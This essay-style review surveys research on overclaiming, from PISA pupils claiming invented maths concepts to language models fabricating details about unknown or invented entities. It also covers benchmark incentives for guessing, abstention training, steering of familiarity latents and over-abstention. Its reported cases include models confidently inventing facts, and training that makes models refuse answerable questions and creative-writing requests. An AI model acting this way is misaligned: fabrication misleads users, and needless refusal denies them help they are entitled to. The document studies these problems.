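*Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) is by far the largest of these studies. It analyzed data from more than 40,000 pupils in nine English-speaking countries who took part in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. In 2012, the survey asked pupils how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, three of which were invented: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction" (Forster, *Serious Scholarly Research on B.S*, 2019).

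Boys overclaimed more than girls, and pupils from richer families more than pupils from poorer ones. Overclaiming was highest in the United States and Canada and lowest in Ireland and Scotland. Pupils who claimed to know the invented concepts were also overconfident and described themselves as hard-working, persistent and popular.

Nikki Shure told Inverse, in *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?*, that the pupils had no clear reason to pretend. The survey was anonymous and their answers had no consequences for them. This weakens the explanation that they were saving face in front of others, although a pupil may still want to believe they are good at mathematics.

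Carelessness is harder to rule out. A pupil who ticks the top box for every question will claim to understand subjunctive scaling and also appear confident, diligent and well liked. Paulhus and colleagues checked for this kind of habit by reversing the direction of one rating scale. It made no difference, but they tested only 44 students. The differences between countries may also partly reflect how teenagers in each country use rating scales. "Proper number" is a weaker foil than the other two because a pupil who has learned about proper fractions could easily think it is real.

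### "The" broken headlight

These questionnaires all used names on a list or in a question about policy, but Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni studied a smaller cue, the word "the". According to Loftus (1975), 100 students watched a short film of a multi-car accident and then answered 22 questions. Six were critical, of which three asked about things that appeared in the film and three about things that did not. Half the students read questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?"

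"The" presupposes that there was a broken headlight and "a" does not, much like the two kinds of question in the previous section. The table shows the students' answers in percent.

| Item | Wording | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the film | "a" | 7 | 55 | 38 |
| Not in the film | "the" | 15 | 72 | 13 |
| In the film | "a" | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| In the film | "the" | 17 | 60 | 23 |

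The word "the" reduced "don't know" answers from 38% to 13% for things that were not in the film. This was the largest change, though textbooks usually report the doubling of false recognition, from 7% to 15%. Most of the students who stopped saying "don't know" presumably said "no", which was correct. For things that were in the film, students also said "don't know" less often, but many more of them wrongly said "no". The definite article seems to have made students feel that they ought to know, so they answered "yes" or "no" more often.

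If "yes" counts as a claim, *d′* is about 0.63 for "a" and 0.08 for "the". The students did not say "yes" to real items more often when the question used "the", which they would have done if the word had only lowered their threshold. The wording seems to have made them worse at telling what they had seen from what they had not. With about 150 answers in each row, this difference in *d′* is only a little larger than chance could produce.

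A false presupposition can also affect what people remember later. In another experiment, Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car on a country road. She asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, and asked the others about its speed without mentioning a barn. The film had no barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

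## Why training can favour an answer over "I don't know"

Students who don't know an exam answer often guess, because they might earn a mark that they would lose by leaving a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models fabricate for a similar reason. They argue that pretraining produces errors even when the data is perfect, and that later training does not remove those errors because the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

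### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues start by assuming that everything in the training data is true. Even then, a model can learn only what the data contain or imply. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can correctly spell sentences it has never seen, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

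To turn this into a bound, they compare writing statements with a simpler task, which is sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture. A model can do the sorting with probabilities it already computes, by marking a statement as true if its probability exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

|*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. Their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Pretraining keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. If a birthday is missing from the data, sorting true claims about it from false ones is a coin toss. The sorting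 error is then near 50%, and nearly every date the model writes is wrong.

How often this happens depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a collection of text states birthdays 1,000 times. Einstein's appears dozens of times, but 200 statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the chance that the next example will be something new. If the text continued, about one birthday in five would belong to someone not yet mentioned. A model that imitates the text well will also give birthdays for such people, and almost all of those birthdays will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

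The exact theorem is weaker for small training sets, because it also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees no minimum error rate for 1,000 examples, a minimum of about 8% for a million, and 18% for 100 million. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the δ term allows.

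The singleton rate does not explain every kind of fabrication. Models are known for inventing references, even though a real paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it also does not cover questions about invented names. It is still indirectly relevant, because a model that has learned to supply dates for people it has no information about will probably do the same for a person who never existed.

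### Grading that gives nothing for abstaining

Post-training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They blame the benchmarks on which developers compete for the hallucinations that remain in real models. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

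Two OpenAI models showed the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Both answered the questions once unchanged and once with an added note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Note about scoring | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
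| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the note, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini attempted almost every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Only about 9% of the answers it added were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

A penalty for wrong answers changes which behavior scores best. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

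*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is more than the 0 for abstaining when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index described earlier, raises the threshold to 50%, and penalties of 3 and 9 raise it to 75% and 90%. Even a small penalty can change a ranking. In the runs without the note, GPT-5-mini would have scored higher than o4-mini if the penalty for each wrong answer had been slightly more than 0.08 points.

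### The arithmetic for an invented name

When a name is unfamiliar to a model, the probability *p* that a guess is correct is the probability that the entity is real multiplied by the probability that the guess would be correct if it were. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, *p* is 0.05. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores 0. A penalty of more than 1/19 of a point for each wrong answer makes abstaining score better on average.

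If an entity certainly doesn't exist, a guess about its details can't be correct (*p* = 0). Guessing then scores lower than abstaining if wrong answers are penalised, and the same if they aren't. Kalai and colleagues state that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, but their proof assumes that some substantive answer is correct. For an invented species, the only correct substantive answer is that it doesn't exist.

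The second probability depends on the question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the incentive is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where a random guess always has some chance of being right. In open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some relevant information. A term's name gives more clues to its meaning than to its date, so the incentive to guess should be stronger for meanings. This fits the earlier results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

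A test that includes invented names can reward abstaining even if it doesn't penalise errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and abstaining earns one point if the entity is invented and nothing if it is real. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly about a real entity, it should abstain unless it assigns a probability above 91% to the entity being real. Ordinary factual benchmarks rarely contain invented entities, so abstaining because a name might be invented almost never improves a model's score.

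### What the incentive argument leaves open

The argument that training rewards guessing does not easily explain models such as GPT-OSS 20B, which rejected nearly all invented terms when asked directly whether they were real but described more than half when asked what they meant. If the direct answers reflect the model's estimate of whether a term is real, it has almost nothing to gain from most of those descriptions. But it also has nothing to lose when training does not penalise errors, so a habit of answering formed on real questions could still carry over to invented terms as a side effect of the incentive.

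Google and Meta both compete on benchmarks that reward guessing, yet Google's Gemma 3 12B fabricated ten times as often as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on PHANTOMBENCH. Pressure that all developers share cannot explain such a large difference. Benchmarks usually influence training indirectly. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but their paper does not measure how much of any model's fabrication comes from those choices.

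The link is more direct when developers reward a model during training for answering a benchmark's questions correctly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a result by Yin in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to hallucinations about software tools. That training gave no reward for any response without the right number, including an admission of uncertainty.

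Incentives are not the whole problem, because models can still guess too often when the prompt states the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, all four had better net scores on that scale than when the prompt did not mention scoring. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models could evidently adjust how readily they answered. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which means they would have done better by declining every question. They either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on their estimates, and a better scoring rule for benchmarks would not fix that by itself.

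*Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 rebuttal of the OpenAI argument, rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, must always produce a next token, so it can only guess, whatever the reward. The premise is correct, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and then to only 1.5% when the instructions changed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can only guess.

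There is also a mathematical claim that hallucination is unavoidable. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Both claims can be true if the proof counts an abstention as a disagreement.

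Stronger evidence would have to separate two causes of invented details: missing knowledge and the reward for answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure real items with unanswerable ones, since the model lacks the answer to both but an honest reply would differ between them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, still lists it as a hypothesis that rewards favor answering. It calls for randomized experiments that vary the rewards and measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstention on the same questions.

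### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Example conversations can also teach a model to answer when it doesn't know the facts. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate an expert's detailed reply about an obscure composer. The model will seldom learn the facts reliably from one example, but many such examples can teach it to give detailed answers about people it knows little about.

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues showed in controlled experiments that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know increased hallucinations when it answered from memory. According to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations could fall at first and rise later in training.

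Becker and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2026 with ordinary instruction data and Qwen 3 4B. They made three versions of the training data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions were meant to differ only in the share of claims in the answers that the base model had already learned. The researchers then asked for biographies of 500 real people.

| Known claims in training answers (%) | Biographies refused (of 500) | Claims supported in the rest (%) |
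|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 |

All three versions contained the same number of refusals, yet the model learned to refuse often only when the other answers stayed within its knowledge. Perhaps the refusals in that version marked a boundary the model could detect. In the other versions, some examples stated unfamiliar facts confidently and others were refusals, so there was no consistent rule to learn. The answers also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first version to 12.6 in the last, and the test used only one base model.

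Kaplan and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2026, which is that new facts interfere with the model's existing ones, so it makes mistakes about things it used to get right. Becker and colleagues describe this as factual forgetting. It could explain an increase in errors about real people, but it fits invented names less well, because the model never had any facts about them to lose.

### Raters who prefer detailed answers

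Preference-based training could also favor invention if raters prefer a full reply to a short admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model scores length and confidence above accuracy, training on it pushes a model toward detailed fabrications. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), DeVilling similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards sounding fluent and assertive over having good grounds for a claim.

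The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, but this does not show that they prefer detailed ones. Kalai and colleagues report that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This would reward padding if developers used such judges in training. A direct test would have raters choose between "I don't recognize that name" and a fluent invented biography, without telling them that the person does not exist.

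Preference-based training can also make a model more likely to decline to answer. Becker and colleagues examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of post-training. After training on example conversations, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies requested, and 30.7% of the claims in the rest were supported. After a further stage of training on preferred and rejected replies, it refused 200, and the supported share rose to 45.7%. On a second test with more varied subjects, the supported share fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. The effect presumably depends on which replies the developers mark as better.

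### Training models to decline

The most direct remedy is to reward abstention during training. If abstaining earns a fraction *t* of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering scores higher on average only when the model's probability of being right, *p*, exceeds *t*. This creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied such a reward in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

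*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a factuality stage in Llama 3's post-training, in which Meta found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and generated refusals to them as training examples. The paper adds that the reports on Qwen 3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This difference may help explain why Llama 3.1 models took the first three places in Bang and colleagues' test. But such a stage can't be necessary for a low rate of invented answers, because Qwen 3 8B did nearly as well as Llama 3.1 8B on PHANTOMBENCH.

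Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, changes the training answers to fit what the model knows. For each factual claim in an answer, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if the base model gives a supporting answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains. With Qwen 3 4B, the method kept about 79% of the factual claims.

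On UnknownBench, the model trained this way refused more questions containing invented words than the one trained on the original answers. The published precision and recall imply that it also refused more questions about real things. The last column gives the sensitivity *d′* from the previous section, with refused unanswerable questions as hits and refused answerable questions as false alarms.

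| Questions | Training | Unanswerable refused (%) | Answerable refused (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About an invented concept (NEC) | Original answers | 43.9 | 11.7 | 1.04 |
| About an invented concept (NEC) | Recall Rewrite | 66.3 | 26.6 | 1.05 |
| Real questions with an invented word inserted | Original answers | 50.7 | 24.2 | 0.72 |
| Real questions with an invented word inserted | Recall Rewrite | 79.1 | 47.3 | 0.88 |

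The method made the model more likely to refuse, but hardly better at telling invented concepts from real ones, for which *d′* barely changed. For the other questions, *d′* improved modestly. Becker and colleagues emphasize a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but a model could score 66.7 by refusing every question. That is close to Recall Rewrite's 68.8 on invented concepts and well above the 56.4 for training on the original answers.

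The extra refusals also occurred on tasks that require no facts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

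## What happens inside a model when it meets an unknown name

Some models reject an invented term when a user asks whether it is real, but define it when the user asks what it means. Perhaps these models compute a signal in both cases that the term is unfamiliar, but the signal affects only some replies. Replies alone can't show whether this is true, so researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it reads the question.

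### Reading and changing activations

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in much of this research, the list has 2,304 numbers, and each of the model's 26 layers updates them. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other components process what is already there. These numbers are called activations, and they depend on the prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

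The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for two groups of prompts, such as questions about real and invented places, and fits a weighted sum that is high for one group and low for the other. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe also works on names left out of the fitting, the activations contain information that separates the groups. A common measure of this separation is the AUC, the chance that a random prompt from the high group scores above a random prompt from the low group. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

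A probe needs labels, but a sparse autoencoder does not. This is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The directions *d* and the constant *b* are the same for every prompt, but the strengths *a* vary. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. Anthropic calls similar units features.

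To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model is running:

*x*(new) = *x* + *αd*.

If pushing the model's activations along a direction changes its replies, that direction can influence them. But a probe may pick up information the model never uses, and a large enough push may cause effects that never occur in ordinary use.

### Latents for known and unknown names

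Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that respond to whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete statements about them, such as who directed a film. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Most of the unknown entities were therefore real but obscure.

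The researchers scored each latent by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones, or the reverse to find latents for unknown entities. They then ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that responded only to athletes would rank low. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second kind was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

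Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-entity latent, the model declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that latent's direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often.

Steering toward fabrication with the known-entity latent had less effect. It lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, "Wilson Brown", whom it had previously declined to discuss. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

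The latents also affected recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by reading from the last token of its name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names. An unfamiliar name could therefore make the model more likely to decline to answer and less able to retrieve facts about the entity.

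The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to decline questions, yet steering with their latents changed the chat model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training repurposed a familiarity signal learned in pretraining. The signal shows much less in the model's answers when a user asks about it directly. When asked to say yes or no to whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly.

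### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar explanation for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace some of the original components, and traced how these features raised or lowered one another's activity on a particular prompt. They then tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

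Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes declining as Claude's default. A question activates features that amount to "can't answer", and Claude answers only if something suppresses them. Michael Jordan's name activates known-entity features that suppress the default, so Claude answers, but the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't, so Claude declines. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude made things up about Batkin when the researchers artificially activated the signals for familiarity.

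Anthropic attributes ordinary fabrication to the same circuit misfiring on half-familiar names. If a scientist's name appears in many bibliographies but the training data contain little else about her, the name may be familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal to answer, and the model then answers without any facts.

This explains fabrication about completely invented names less well, because those names should be the least familiar. It could still apply when parts of a name are familiar, which would fit the higher fabrication rates on Bang and colleagues' shuffled names, since these consist of real words. Nobody seems to have traced the features for such names. Claude 3 Haiku, the previous model in the same line, often fabricated in that test, so either its default was much weaker or invented names can often override it.

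The evidence for the circuit also comes from one model and a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and describe the published cases as existence proofs. The "I don't know" features respond to more than missing knowledge. In another example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, instructing a model to play a small child made such a feature more active, even though the model could normally answer the question.

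### Whether the model uses the latents

The strongest challenge to the steering evidence comes from Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They began by reproducing Ferrando and colleagues' results in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 entities kept aside for testing, the known-entity latent had an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. (Ferrando and colleagues' method of searching for stock phrases would have given 92% for the second figure, so some of their near-total refusal may come from the scoring.)

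The published steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activations. In normal use, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7 on a second set of 400 questions. Steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li therefore set the latent either to a high but natural value or to the steered value, and only at the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstentions (of 400) | Rate (%) |
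|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8) | 148 | 37.0 |
| 15.5 (exceeded by about one prompt in twenty) | 154 | 38.5 |
| 117.8 (far above the natural range) | 196 | 49.0 |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Only the extreme value had a clear effect, raising abstention by 12 points. The published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name, raised it by 46 points.

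Another test swapped the latents' values between matched questions. In 148 pairs, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown-entity questions. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value into the known-entity questions reproduced 12% of this difference, or about five questions. Copying in the other direction removed 7%, or about three. The same swaps with the known-entity latent reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was distinguishable from zero.

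The known-entity latent also did not explain better recall. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name of something, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, so the useful information was at that token. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

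One objection is that the model could spread familiarity over many latents, so that changing one has little effect. Che and Li addressed this by testing a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying values along this direction from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but copying them the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma, the first copy reproduced 27% and the second removed 61%. So natural differences in familiarity can affect abstention. Llama may also abstain through other mechanisms, since it still abstained when Che and Li removed the signal at that one token.

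These results are compatible with Ferrando and colleagues' broad idea, but not with a single latent acting as the switch. Besides making the model admit ignorance, the steering raised the number of replies that rejected the entity or the question's premise from 43 to 105 out of 400, even though the entities came from Wikidata and nearly all should be real.

### Invented names that activations separate but replies do not

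In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 similar questions about real things. From the fifth layer onward, a linear probe separated the two groups of questions perfectly, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often.

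A perfect score is less impressive when names like "Norlandia" look invented, because a probe could rely on their odd spelling. Galeone and colleagues answer that the activations also distinguish obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993 for a single attention head. Spelling is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the result also suggests that the probe measures familiarity, which is a poor guide to whether an obscure thing exists.

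Their main geometric claim is weaker. They report that the detection and refusal directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they examined. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.) They built each direction from two lists of words that might begin a reply, taking the model's average output vector for one list and subtracting the average for the other. The lists for the two directions overlap. "I" is on the cautious side of both, "The" is on the opposite side of both, and "It" is on different sides.

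With two lists of five words for detection and two lists of four for refusal, and word vectors of equal length that are otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

(1/5 × 1/4) ÷ (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11.

The small positive cosine that recurs across models may therefore come largely from the choice of words. The failed steering attempts don't depend on it.

Galeone and colleagues had more success with a mixture of the two directions. It raised the refusal rate from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on more plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". With the mixture, the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real subjects. Each group of inventions had only 30 questions.

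A single latent does not seem to be more useful for control in a larger model. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model. The best latent had an AUC of 0.814, but steering with it did not change how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. Disabling 200 latents made the replies worse, raising wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reducing correct ones from 8% to zero. Because so few answers were correct to begin with, it is hard to tell how this intervention would affect questions the model normally answers well.

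Steering can still help, whether or not it uses the model's normal mechanism. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, reports that steering along directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities can change a model's behavior with little disruption. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues build the effect into the weights, which removes the need to adjust activations while the model runs.

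### Before the first word

By the end of the prompt, a model's activations may already indicate whether it will abstain or give a wrong answer. Kazei tested this on three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 784 factual questions and a probe on the activations at the last token of each prompt. The wording of a question can also predict the outcome, so Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that had no access to the activations.

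The probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers at separating refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point lead in Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. In the first two models, then, the activations contain information about the coming reply that the wording does not reveal.

Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training cutoff. Another 153 questions concerned obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got 102 of these wrong and declined none. Nearly every question about later events names a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to elicit refusals. He concludes that the cutoff triggers refusal in this model and that uncertainty about the answer does not.

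That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model usually abstained on Jung and Gonen's invented names, few of which could have looked like recent events. The two tests define abstention differently, but the contrast may also arise because the model fabricates when a subject is partly familiar. The Academy Awards are familiar to it even if the 1968 winner isn't, whereas "entermolecule chemistry" is entirely unfamiliar. If so, Qwen3-1.7B would fabricate under much the same conditions that Anthropic describes for Claude.

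The two accounts differ about the default. Kazei found no distinct feature for fabrication in Qwen3-1.7B and describes it as the ordinary process of answering with a fact missing. Refusal was the separate behavior. Steering toward it could make nearly every reply open like a refusal, usually with the word "As", but only about a third of these replies went on to refuse, and the rest returned to answering the question. Inserting the opening words without changing the activations produced the same proportion of refusals. The steering direction seems to control how a reply starts more than whether the model goes on to answer. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact.

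Kazei's paper is a single-author preprint in which Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies. Its grades agreed fairly well with those from a Google model with web search (κ = 0.78).

### Beliefs about existence

A model that relied on familiarity alone would treat well-known fictional characters as real. Harry Potter, for example, is far more familiar than most real people. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured how well models separate real, fictional and made-up things. They mainly studied how training on invented documents changes a model's beliefs, but they also tested unmodified models.

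Researchers gave language models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average probability of "real" was 78.0 percentage points higher for real things, such as penicillin, than for made-up ones, such as tavoxidine and "Orrenhaus Labs". It was 86.5 percentage points higher for real things than for well-known fiction. On this test, the model clearly distinguishes real things from the other two groups, but not fiction from made-up names, since it gives "real" a low probability for both.

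Linear probes showed a smaller gap. Nutter and colleagues trained the probes to distinguish true from false factual statements on unrelated subjects, then applied them to statements that something exists. The gap between real and made-up things was 28.6 points in Llama 3.3 70B and 30.0 points in Qwen3-14B, where real things scored about 76% on average and made-up ones about 45%. The probes may have missed part of the signal because existence claims differ from the statements used to train them.

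Llama 3.3 70B also described many of the invented names in Bang and colleagues' test. But the two tests used different names, and invented names vary in how real they seem, so the results don't show that the model registered those names as fake and described them anyway. Before any extra training, the same model gave an average probability of 38.5% to "real" for the invented entities that later appeared in the training documents. For the other made-up names, the average can't have been above 22%, given the 78-point gap. A better test would measure the probability the model gives to "real" for each name and then ask it to describe that name.

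Further training can also weaken these distinctions. When Nutter and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B on documents about other invented things, its gap between real and made-up entities fell from 78.0 to 22.6 points. The same kind of training raised the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. Llama kept a gap of 66.1 points when they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. A developer who trains a chat model on synthetic documents could therefore make it more likely to treat made-up entities as real, even ones those documents never mention. The tests didn't measure whether it would also invent more details about them.

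## When models deny or decline things that are real

A model's fabrication rate means little without a measure of how often the same model wrongly denies that real things exist or declines to discuss them.

The mildest error is over-abstention, in which a model declines an answerable question about something real. For example, a model asked about *Nesomys narindaensis*, the extinct rodent from Madagascar mentioned earlier, might reply that it has no information. The user gets no answer but can look elsewhere. If the model replies that no such species exists, it has made a false denial, and a user who believes it may stop looking. A model can also deny a well-known event because it happened after the training data ended.

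### Caution and discernment

Bang and colleagues measured over-abstention with two sets of questions written from Wikipedia pages, which most models' training data should include. One set has 5,000 short questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The other has 250 requests for a paragraph or more, such as a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion.

The table shows the share of these questions that each of six models declined, alongside the model's average fabrication rate on invented names. It also gives *d′*, the measure of sensitivity from the overclaiming studies, counting attempts at real questions as hits and fabrications as false alarms.

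| Model | Fabrication rate (%) | Short questions declined (%) | *d′* | Long questions declined (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 56.8 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 20.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
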